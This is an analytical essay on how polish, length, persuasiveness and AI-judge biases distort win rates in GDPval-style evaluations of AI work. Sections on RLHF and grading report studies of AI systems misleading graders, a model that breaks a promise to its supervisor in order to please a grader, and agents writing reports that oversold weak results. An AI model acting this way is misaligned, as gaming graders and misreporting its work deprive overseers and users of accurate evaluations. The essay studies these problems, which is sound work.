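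The table shows no specific failure for about 70% of each model's losses. Claude's failures add up to about 15% of comparisons, but graders preferred the expert's work in 52%. For GPT-5, the figures are 18% and 61%. In many of the unexplained losses, the grader presumably found both deliverables usable and liked the expert's better. Polish could easily have decided some of those cases.

A list of failures also doesn't show why graders preferred the AI's work when it won, and misleading polish would distort the score most in those cases. People don't always know what swayed them, so a grader impressed by a tidy report might sincerely write that it was more thorough.

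### Correcting for length and style

Instead of asking voters for their reasons, testers can estimate the effect of style from the votes themselves. The best-known attempt is from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site added four features of style to the Bradley–Terry model that produced its ratings. In simplified form, the new model is

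log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each γ measures how strongly one of these differences affects votes, and a regression estimates the strengths and γ values together. The strengths then serve as ratings with the effect of style removed.

LMSYS measured each difference as a share of the total,

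(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B),

and then normalized it. An answer of 520 words is hardly longer than one of 500, and the formula gives a difference of about 0.02. An answer of 40 words is twice as long as one of 20, and the same gap of 20 words gives a difference of 0.33.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual after normalizing, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other gains about 43 Elo points. That would give it 56% of the votes if the two models were otherwise equal.

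The correction greatly changed some models' ranks. The table shows their ranks before and after, for all questions and for a set of harder ones.

| Model | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th to 4th | 2nd to 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th to 10th | 14th to 7th |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th to 11th | 4th to 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th to 18th | 5th to 13th |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small, cheap models, had surprisingly ranked level with or above much larger ones. The correction lowered their rankings, which made the results much less surprising. The top-ranked model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

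Other testers have since used the same approach. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, while the number of emojis made almost no difference once the regression included tone and the other features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and how long the answer took to load. Chatbot Arena's successor added terms for two more biases in May 2026, including one that favored the answer on the left, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

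Corrections like these also reduce the reward for gaming the votes. *From Lists to Emojis* warns that AI models can climb such rankings by exploiting a taste for lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also reports that biased examples can create a strong preference for a format even when they make up less than 1% of the training data.

The effect may be smaller in GDPval, whose expert graders are less likely to be swayed by a pleasant layout than visitors to a public website.

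### When length is content

The main weakness of style control is that an answer may be longer because it contains more of what the user needs. For example, a warning not to take a medicine with alcohol makes an answer about that medicine both longer and better. The regression has a term for length but none for the warning, so it attributes to length some of the votes the answer got because of the warning. It then lowers the score of any model that writes long answers, even if they are long because they are thorough.

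LMSYS acknowledges this problem, and its own results include a similar one. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the team corrected for formatting but not length, and fell to 0.031 when it also corrected for length. Much of the apparent appeal of lists arose because long answers have more of them. Some of the apparent appeal of length may likewise come from factors the regression doesn't measure.

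In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI graders marked short answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers to the same question scored better because they covered more of the criteria, and each grader's median correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74. The graders did not seem to favour length itself. One of the two AI models that wrote the answers used about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, yet their average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868. A length correction based on the relationship within questions would have unfairly marked down the model that used more words.

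One way around this is to vary the length of answers deliberately. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two AI models for concise, normal and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios, and used the results to adjust the scores of ten models. Even this doesn't isolate length, because a model asked for more detail also changes what it includes. The paper therefore treats the adjusted scores as a check on its results and doesn't claim to have removed the influence of length.

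### Length penalties in medical tests

Adjusting for length is now normal on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. An AI grader checks each answer against criteria that physicians wrote, so a long answer has more chances to earn points. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported length-adjusted scores of 63.4% for Astra and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, a version based on the questions clinicians ask. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also uses length-adjusted scores for both versions of the test.

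The adjustment can reverse a result. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (Heo, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of rewarding a medical AI model during training. In one, an AI judge checked each criterion separately and added up the points. In the other, the judge considered all the criteria together and gave a single score.

| Reward during training | HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | Adjusted | HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | Adjusted |
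|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for each criterion | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| One overall score | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

The model that earned points for each criterion learned to write answers about twice as long. It met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9% for the other model. It did better than the other model on both tests before the adjustment, but worse on both after it. Heo and colleagues chose the single overall score for their final model.

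That was probably the right choice, but the adjusted score of 3.8 looks too harsh for answers that scored 56.2 on content. A doctor might find everything she needed in one of the long answers, or she might give up halfway through. The size of the penalty reflects a judgment about how much her time is worth, and a doctor in an emergency department would choose a larger penalty than one preparing a lecture.

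Answers can sometimes be shortened without a visible drop in score. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) gave a medical AI system a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters per answer. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score on HealthBench Professional went from 61.7% to 62.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The new version also changed how the system checked its answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

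### Holding the content fixed

A cleaner way to measure the effect of polish is to show graders the same content in two layouts. *CITECHOICE* (2026) uses this design to study which documents AI search agents cite. For each of 113 documents, it compares a version in continuous prose with one written from the same facts but with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. Because an AI rewrite can also change the wording, it adds a version that keeps every word of the prose in order and only puts each sentence on its own line.

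The same design would work with GDPval's graders. A designer could put the AI's content into the expert's layout without changing a word or a number, and graders could compare the result with the expert's original. In the earlier example, the AI's score would fall from 64% to 43%. With one comparison for each of the 220 public tasks, the margin of error would be just under 7 points, so 43% would be barely far enough below 50% to show that the AI was behind. Graders could also compare the AI's content in its own layout with the same content in the expert's layout. If they preferred the AI's layout 70% of the time, its advantage over the expert's layout would be about 150 Elo points.

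In some tasks, presentation can't be changed without also changing content. Choosing what to put on a slide is a decision about both, and a chart can make a trend easier to see than a table of the same numbers does.

A cheaper option is to grade appearance separately, as Artificial Analysis does on AA-Briefcase. *DocReward* (2025) includes instructions for an AI judge that compares images of documents' pages on professionalism, layout and readability. Testers could add this kind of grade to a regression like LMSYS's, where it would suit office files better than a count of headings. They would still face the problem that careful experts' work may be both better presented and more accurate.

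### Polished but empty work

In an office, a polished but empty document wastes the recipient's time. AI output of this kind is nicknamed "workslop". Suppose the theatre manager asks an AI for a fundraising plan and forwards it to five board members. The plan has a cover page, a timeline and confident headings, but no donors' names and no amounts. If each board member reads for 20 minutes before noticing the gaps, they lose 100 minutes in total. If the plan had been a page of rough notes, they might have noticed in two minutes each, or ten in total.

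Polish can also make an AI appear to save time when it doesn't. Suppose better formatting raises GPT-5's win rate from 39% to 44% without improving the content. In the formula that Patwardhan and colleagues use to estimate time saved, the expert now redoes 5 fewer tasks in every 100, which saves about 20 minutes per task on average. But the content of the additional drafts she accepts hasn't improved, and if it isn't good enough, a colleague or client will have to fix it later. The formula doesn't count that time.

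GDPval's graders are better able to catch such work than most people who receive it. They have the source files, a second attempt to compare it with, and paid time to look closely. A board member with 20 minutes and no second plan is much less likely to notice what is missing. Even if polish has little effect on GDPval's scores, it could have a large effect on which AI work people accept in their jobs.

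## Whether graders reward persuasiveness

A budget can also win because it is well argued. Suppose the theatre manager receives two budgets as plain emails. One keeps ticket sales at last year's level, and the other raises them by 8% because a festival is returning to town and a rival venue will be closed for repairs. The second email is more convincing, but it is wrong if the organizers canceled the festival last week.

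Persuasiveness is how well a deliverable convinces a grader that it is right, whether or not it is. An unpolished deliverable can be persuasive, as the email shows. Polish also isn't enough to convince a grader when the content is obviously wrong, as in a beautiful slide deck that forecasts more ticket sales than the theatre has seats.

A grader comparing two budgets may vote for the AI's because it is tidier, even if she knows the expert's forecast is more accurate. Telling her to ignore appearance could change her vote. A grader persuaded by a misleading argument wrongly believes the AI's forecast is more accurate. Telling her to vote only on accuracy won't help, because she thinks she already does, and her written explanation will praise the forecast. Correcting for length and style won't help much either, because the misleading argument remains when the formatting is gone.

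Graders are usually right to favor a convincing argument, because correct work tends to have better evidence behind it. Persuasiveness distorts a win rate only when wrong work convinces graders nearly as often as correct work does.

### How training can reward it

AI companies train models partly on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. Training then adjusts the first model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

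Suppose a share c of a model's answers is correct. Graders approve of a correct answer with probability a and of an incorrect one with probability f. The overall approval rate is

c × a + (1 − c) × f.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and graders approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 60% of all answers. Training could raise that to 70% by making three quarters of the answers correct. It could also reach 70% by making the wrong answers more convincing, so that graders approve 60% of them, while half the answers remain wrong. If the reward is based on graders' approval, both changes earn the same reward.

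Each extra percentage point of correct answers raises approval by a − f points, where a and f are the approval rates for correct and wrong answers. This gain falls from 0.4 points at the start to 0.2 once f reaches 60%. A model therefore gains less approval from being right as its wrong answers become more convincing.

For graders to reward persuasiveness over correctness, they must be short of time, and the work must be difficult to check and its errors hard to spot. If a budget's total doesn't match its columns, an accountant can find the mistake in a minute, and a persuasive argument won't hide it. Being right must also be harder for the model than being convincing. A model that can easily find the correct answer gains little by defending a wrong one.

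### An experiment with hurried graders

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models, now long outdated. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote short programs. People judged answers to 250 questions from each task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers each had three minutes per question. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

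The team trained the reading model in two ways, each with its own reward model. One imitated human judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. The team rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
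|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Graders' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that graders accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

True correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the readers were less accurate than a coin toss. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so neither group had become lazy. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

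### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original study's code and reported serious flaws. During training, the reading model received only a short piece of each story, and for about 86 to 88% of the questions that piece didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it had no way to check whether an answer was right.

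The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, gave both models the full story, and let the reading model reason before it answered. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original training, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The choice of model must also have contributed to the original result, which Chandna and colleagues blame entirely on the missing text. When they removed the text again in a follow-up and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They also count a result as a failure only if accuracy falls, but a model that gains approval while its accuracy stays flat would distort a win rate too.

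They did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three setups. The cuts in the programming task were milder and affected roughly a third of the problem descriptions. In the LessWrong version, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect in that task. The original team replies in the same version that a reward model without the story imitates a person with no time to read it. That is a fair reason to hide the story from the reward model, but not from the model that has to answer.

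Wen and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the grader has access to the truth, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading.

Later studies have found that approval and quality diverged in other setups. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. In a test with a marketplace scenario, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common.

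*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training in which an AI evaluator supplied the reward. Accuracy improved strongly at first but collapsed much later, while the reward kept climbing. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. A short training run, or a test that stopped when accuracy peaked, could have seemed to prove that the evaluator was safe to optimize against.

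### Confident wording

Graders can also misjudge accuracy when nobody has trained a model on their verdicts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make AI models write in either an assertive or a cautious tone. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the texts, another marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

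The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They marked factual errors more often in the cautious texts than in texts in the models' normal tone, apparently because the hesitant tone made them suspicious. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts than in the normal ones. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false.

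Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, but this is harder to interpret because a more confident tone may be justified in a good answer. The comparison of errors is better evidence, though the researchers who supplied the expert judgments knew what they were testing for.

Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-paid annotators would reduce the problem. GDPval's graders fit that description much better than crowdworkers do. A lawyer knows from experience that confident memos can be wrong, and has probably gotten into trouble by believing one. She may still be less careful when a memo sounds confident about an area of law she doesn't practice.

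### When persuasion helps the truth

In some settings, more persuasive AI makes people more accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates in which two AI debaters read a story and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

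| What the judge had | Human judges' accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60% | 48% |
| One AI advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Two AI debaters | 88% | 76% |

The lone advocate argued for the wrong answer half the time. To make the debaters and advocates more persuasive, the team generated several versions of each argument and had another model choose the most convincing one. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advocates did. The team measured this trend only with AI judges, because the human study compared the formats using strong debaters and didn't vary their skill in the same way.

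Persuasive skill helped both debaters, but it helped the one with the correct answer more, because that debater could quote better evidence and point out flaws in the opponent's argument. When a single advocate argues for a wrong answer, there is no opponent to do either.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they held. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single advocate lowered it by 1.3%.

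*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. Accuracy on related topics went from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper reports as a carryover of the benefit, but the p-value is 1.0, so this is no evidence of a real improvement.

All of this work depends on the judge having something to check. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Their judges had less information than the debaters but were not less able, so the results may not hold for an AI that reasons better than its judge.

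GDPval's comparisons fall between a debate and a lone advocate. The grader sees two deliverables, but neither responds to the other. The accountant's budget may assume flat ticket sales without mentioning the festival, because the accountant didn't know anyone would base a forecast on it. The difference between the two forecasts might still prompt the grader to look for its cause. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier study of "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate advocate for each answer. Double consultancy was the strongest of that study's alternatives to debate, which suggests that a second, independent deliverable gives the grader some protection.

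### Reports that oversold their results

In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which describes a case where researchers could compare AI agents' reports with what the agents had achieved. Two models each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a better way of training AI. The goal was to match a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

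GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models still wrote reports that implied success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by luck more likely. Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

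Owen and Bye note that the reports weren't directly untrue. A grader who checked each sentence might have found nothing false and still been misled. The researchers found the problem because they could inspect the runs and the models' reasoning, and had the human method's score for comparison. GDPval's graders see the finished files but not how the AI produced them.

The study shows that current models can produce misleading accounts of weak work without being asked to. It doesn't show how many graders the reports would have fooled, since its own reviewers weren't fooled. It covers a single research problem and doesn't establish that training on approval caused the overstatement.

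Graders who already know enough about a task should be hard to mislead with a persuasive answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had agents spend six days on the research questions from two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the work. The agents completed all the engineering, but these graders could see that they had made no substantial progress on the research questions. The closest equivalent in GDPval would be the expert who wrote the task. That expert couldn't grade blind, because they would recognize their own deliverable, but they could list the likely mistakes before anyone else grades the task.

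### Training to please a grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests an earlier step in the mechanism: whether training makes a model do what it believes its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training.

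They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a coding task, which it could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
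|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, regardless of what the documents said OpenAI's leaders preferred. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style when they averaged over 14 tests, though it was strong in some tests and weak or uncertain in others. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two parties other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, behavior changed much less over training.

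None of these tests involved persuading a person, and the grader in the documents was a program. The study doesn't show how much of the tendency would survive the safety training that models get before release. But it does suggest that training can teach a model to aim for the grader's verdict instead of the intended result. The two usually coincide when the grader can check the work, but otherwise a convincing mistake may get as good a verdict as a correct answer.

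### What changes with an hour or more

GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes, compared with about three minutes for Wen and colleagues' readers and ten for their programmers. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 15 minutes for one of the passages, so the readers did not have time to read it even once. GDPval's graders have time to read everything, and they know the occupation.

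In the reading experiment, the correct answer was the one several people had chosen without a time limit, so the graders' errors were mostly ones that more time would have fixed. Applying its error rates to GDPval would be a mistake.

Extra time helps graders less when the evidence is not in the files. An accountant can check last year's ticket sales against the source spreadsheet, but she has to think of looking up the claim about the festival. A lawyer may accept a confident statement about foreign tax law because checking it properly would take a day. Even with nearly two hours, graders have to choose which claims to check, and a persuasive deliverable can make a weak claim seem too obvious to check.

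Even a modest effect could matter for comparing models. Suppose an AI's work contains a serious hidden error on 20% of tasks. Suppose also that graders prefer its work 85% of the time when they see no serious error, and never when they find one. If they find 80% of the errors, the AI's win rate is 71.4%. If the next version makes the same errors but defends them better, so that graders find only half, its win rate is 76.5%, about five points higher, although the work is no better. OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ by 1.9 points.

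None of these studies measured how often experts who have an hour or more to grade professional work accept convincing errors. The rate is probably far below the 48 to 70% that Wen and colleagues found after training, and it probably differs a lot between a spreadsheet and a legal strategy. OpenAI could estimate the effect of persuasiveness by randomly giving graders 20 minutes, two hours or a full day with the same pairs of deliverables, and asking which deliverable is more accurate separately from which they prefer. If the AI's lead on accuracy shrank as graders got more time, its work had seemed more accurate than it was.

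## What changes when the grader is an AI model

More graders, longer sessions and repeated verdicts would make win rates easier to trust, but experts are expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of a first review at $86, so the 1,980 comparisons OpenAI collected for each model would cost about $170,000. Experts work faster when they return to a task, but even at one hour per comparison the total would be about $94,000. Both figures assume median wages, and experienced professionals usually charge more.

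Human grading is too expensive for a leaderboard that ranks hundreds of models. On 1 July 2026, the original version of GDPval-AA listed at least 312 entries, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*. Grading them all the way OpenAI did would cost at least $29 million. Testers therefore use AI models as graders, which are much faster and cheaper and can grade again whenever a new model comes out.

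### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval from GPT-5 and trained it to compare deliverables the way the experts do. For each comparison, it receives the request, the reference files, the two deliverables and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It then picks the better deliverable. For the theatre budget, the criteria might be that every production is included and that the totals match the source files. Experts wrote the rubrics, and other experts from the same occupation reviewed them. An AI model suggested improvements, and an expert checked every revision.

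Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as unsuitable for the automated grader. It had no internet access, so it couldn't grade tasks that involved finding and downloading music. It could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks in other languages. It also handled sounds other than speech poorly. Some experts had used fonts that the grader's software lacked. The substitute fonts could spoil the layout of their pages and lose them votes for a fault that wasn't in the file.

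On the remaining tasks, the automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If chance agreement is about 59% here too, the automated grader's agreement rate is only about 7 points above chance, compared with about 12 for the experts.

The simple model of grading errors gives a similar picture. If an expert is right with probability q and the AI grader with probability r, and their errors are independent, then

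agreement = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r).

If an expert's verdict is correct 82% of the time (q) and the AI grader agrees with the expert 65.7% of the time, the AI grader is correct about 74% of the time (r). The majority verdict of three such graders would be correct about 83% of the time, slightly better than one expert, and would still be far cheaper. This assumes that the graders' errors are independent, but three runs of the same model will often make the same mistake.

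### Why agreement with experts is the wrong target

It seems natural to judge an AI grader by how often it agrees with experts, and to improve it until it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. This works reasonably well when the experts' mistakes are random. A perfect grader would then agree with an expert 82% of the time, because that is how often the expert is right. Two experts agree only 71% of the time, so an AI grader that agreed with experts more often than that might be better than a single expert.

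The target fails when experts tend to make the same mistake. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, experts make only random mistakes on 90. In each of the other ten, one contract looks better but contains a flaw that nine in ten lawyers overlook. The table compares a perfect grader with one that always gives the verdict most experts would give.

| | Perfect grader's agreement with an expert | Imitator's agreement with an expert |
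|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary comparisons | 82% | 82% |
| 10 comparisons with a hidden flaw | 10% | 90% |
| All 100 | 75% | 83% |

A perfect grader would agree with human experts less often than a grader that imitates them, because it would find flaws the experts miss. A developer who chose between the two by their agreement with experts would therefore pick the imitator. Training a grader on the experts' verdicts would also teach it to overlook the flaws they missed.

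Blind spots matter most for superb work, where the important differences are ones most experts don't notice. A rubric may not help, since it contains only what its writers thought of. If they didn't expect an accountant to find the double heating payment, no criterion will reward finding it. The automated grader could still give credit for it, but neither its rubric nor its training on the experts' verdicts would make that likely.

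### Favoring its own work

AI graders also have biases. The best known is a tendency to favor text written by the same model, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng described in 2024 in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. A company that grades with its own model could therefore overrate its products without meaning to.

GDPval's automated grader shows signs of this. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with experts less often on the work of capable OpenAI models, and they connect the drop with the 2024 finding. Some drop was to be expected, because close comparisons are harder for any grader. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why agreement came closest to the human level on other companies' models, since those included the strongest model in the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

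Low agreement with experts on OpenAI's models could mean that the automated grader favors those models or that it is too harsh on them. Comparing the win rates that experts and the automated grader give each model would be more informative. For example, if experts gave GPT-5 a 39% win rate and the automated grader gave it 50%, while both gave Claude about 48%, the grader would be favoring GPT-5.

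The bias may be weaker when a grader checks specific facts than when it chooses between whole documents, because checking whether a memo mentions the indemnity cap, for example, leaves little room for preference. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, three AI judges mark each deliverable against a median of 55 pass-or-fail criteria. Artificial Analysis checked whether these judges favored models from their own families and found "minimal bias", though it gives no figure.

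### Order, length and confidence

An AI grader may also prefer whichever deliverable comes first, or whichever comes second. Testers can make this fair by randomizing the order, as Artificial Analysis does on GDPval-AA, but the bias still adds noise. If a judge picks the first deliverable regardless of its content in 20% of comparisons, and the better model would otherwise win 75%, its score is

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%.

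Neither model gains an unfair advantage, but the gap between them shrinks. Showing each pair in both orders costs twice as much, but it reveals how often the verdict flips, and testers can count the pairs where it flips as ties.

Randomizing the order of the reports doesn't correct for an AI grader's bias toward longer ones. A model can exploit this bias in training, as Heo and colleagues' medical model did when it learned to earn more points from an AI judge by writing much longer answers.

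Confident wording can mislead an AI grader that can't check the facts. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments became less accurate as a lone advocate became more persuasive. Those judges were models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are probably better, but they aren't necessarily less biased, and even a very capable judge can't verify a figure if it doesn't have the source.

### Three judges on AA-Briefcase

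AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, shows how testers now try to limit these biases. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the test has 91 private tasks from four fictional projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The models must find what they need among thousands of files, including emails, interview transcripts and spreadsheets, and produce memos, slides and other documents.

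AI judges mark each deliverable against a rubric, for instance on whether it used the correct evidence. They also compare it with another model's deliverable, once on analytical quality and once on presentation. A model that wins mainly because of its slides should therefore have a higher rating for presentation than for analysis. However, the layout may still influence a judge who is comparing the analysis. The main leaderboard also combines all three results into one rating, which doesn't show where a model's lead comes from.

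Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the comparisons, and slightly older models from the same three companies mark the rubrics. Each verdict comes from one judge, not a panel, and the three rotate so that each handles a similar share.

Rotating between judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reduces favoritism but doesn't remove it. Suppose each judge picks its own company's deliverable 60% of the time when two deliverables are equally good. With Claude as the only judge, Claude models would gain about 70 Elo points over everyone else. With three judges taking turns, the biases cancel out between the three companies. But a Claude model would still win (60% + 50% + 50%) / 3, or about 53%, of comparisons with an equally good model from Meta, which has no judge on the panel. That is an unfair lead of about 23 Elo points.

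Whether a judge's favoritism affects a ranking depends on how close the models are. On Artificial Analysis' current GDPval-AA leaderboard, which uses the same three judges, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Meta's Muse Wonder Full by 9 points. On the ordinary Elo scale, the Claude judge could produce that lead by picking Claude's work in only about 54% of matches between equally good work, so favoritism could easily decide the ranking. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the same Meta model by 82 points. The judge would have to pick Claude's work about 85% of the time to produce that lead, so favoritism is very unlikely to explain it.

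Gemini is the only grader on GDPval-AA's panel that can handle audio and video directly, so Artificial Analysis sends it every comparison that involves either. On those tasks, no other grader's scores offset any preference Gemini has for Google's models.

Length may matter more on AA-Briefcase than the three-way split suggests. To compare analytical quality, the grader judges which deliverable is more "thorough", and the longer one will often seem so. Artificial Analysis adjusts for length on its medical tests but mentions no such adjustment for AA-Briefcase.

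The rubric judges also can't check citations. They receive the deliverable but not the source files it cites, and their instructions are to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". A memo with an invented but precise page reference could therefore pass. The judges will catch an invented figure if the rubric states the correct one, but a rubric can't state every fact in a long memo. Harvey LAB-AA does better by using one AI judge to search the deliverable for claims that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and another to try to dismiss each accusation before it counts. This check compares the deliverable only with the case documents, so it can still miss a misreading of the law itself.

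### Adjusting for the quality of the judges

AA-Briefcase, like GDPval-AA, uses Crowd-BT to allow for mistakes by the judges. Let p be the probability that deliverable A would beat deliverable B under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and let η be the judge's quality. In the standard form of Crowd-BT,

P(judge prefers A) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p).

A judge with η = 1 votes as Bradley–Terry predicts. With η = 0.5, the judge prefers A half the time whatever the deliverables contain, so its votes carry no information. Noisy grading shrinks the estimated lead, and Crowd-BT undoes some of that shrinkage. If p is 80% and η is 0.9, A gets 74% of the votes. Ordinary Bradley–Terry would turn those votes into a lead of about 182 Elo points, while Crowd-BT recovers the 80% and gives a lead of 241.

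In the standard model, each judge has its own η, so the votes of unreliable judges count for less. Artificial Analysis instead fits η for each type of comparison from past verdicts, which seems to mean that all three judges share one value for analysis and another for presentation. If so, the adjustment corrects for the overall noise in the comparisons but doesn't give the least reliable judge less weight. For the rubric results, η is 1, because the better model is calculated directly from the criteria the judges have marked.

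Giving each judge its own reliability parameter η, as Crowd-BT does, would not correct a bias that most of the judges share. Crowd-BT has no answer key, so it estimates each judge's reliability from how well that judge's votes fit the overall ranking. If two judges prefer longer memos and the third checks the figures, the third judge's votes will fit the ranking worst, and Crowd-BT would treat the best judge as the least reliable.

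The table shows how much each measure can do.

| Problem | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Many comparisons, Crowd-BT | Little, if the estimate of η is right |
| Preference for the first or second deliverable | Random order | Extra noise |
| Preference for the judge's own company | Three judges from different companies | An advantage over companies with no judge |
| Attractive layout | Separate vote on presentation | Any influence on the vote about analysis |
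| Length or confident tone that all three judges like | None | The full bias |
| Knowledge that all three judges lack | None | The full error |

### Mollick's objections

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people use AI at work, has repeatedly criticized these tests. In April 2026, when Gemini 3.1 was GDPval-AA's only judge, he wrote on X that having it grade other models on public questions "tells us nothing", according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026). He wanted people to stop reporting the results. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took Mollick's view to be that good data requires paying for real judges. Mowshowitz disagreed, calling the test "noisy but fine".

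One way to judge this dispute is to check whether GDPval-AA and OpenAI's GDPval rank models in the same order. The ratings below are from systems-analysis.ru, date from July 2026, and use the test's original scale.

| Model | GDPval-AA rating | GDPval, wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1753 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1674 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1294 | 38.8% |
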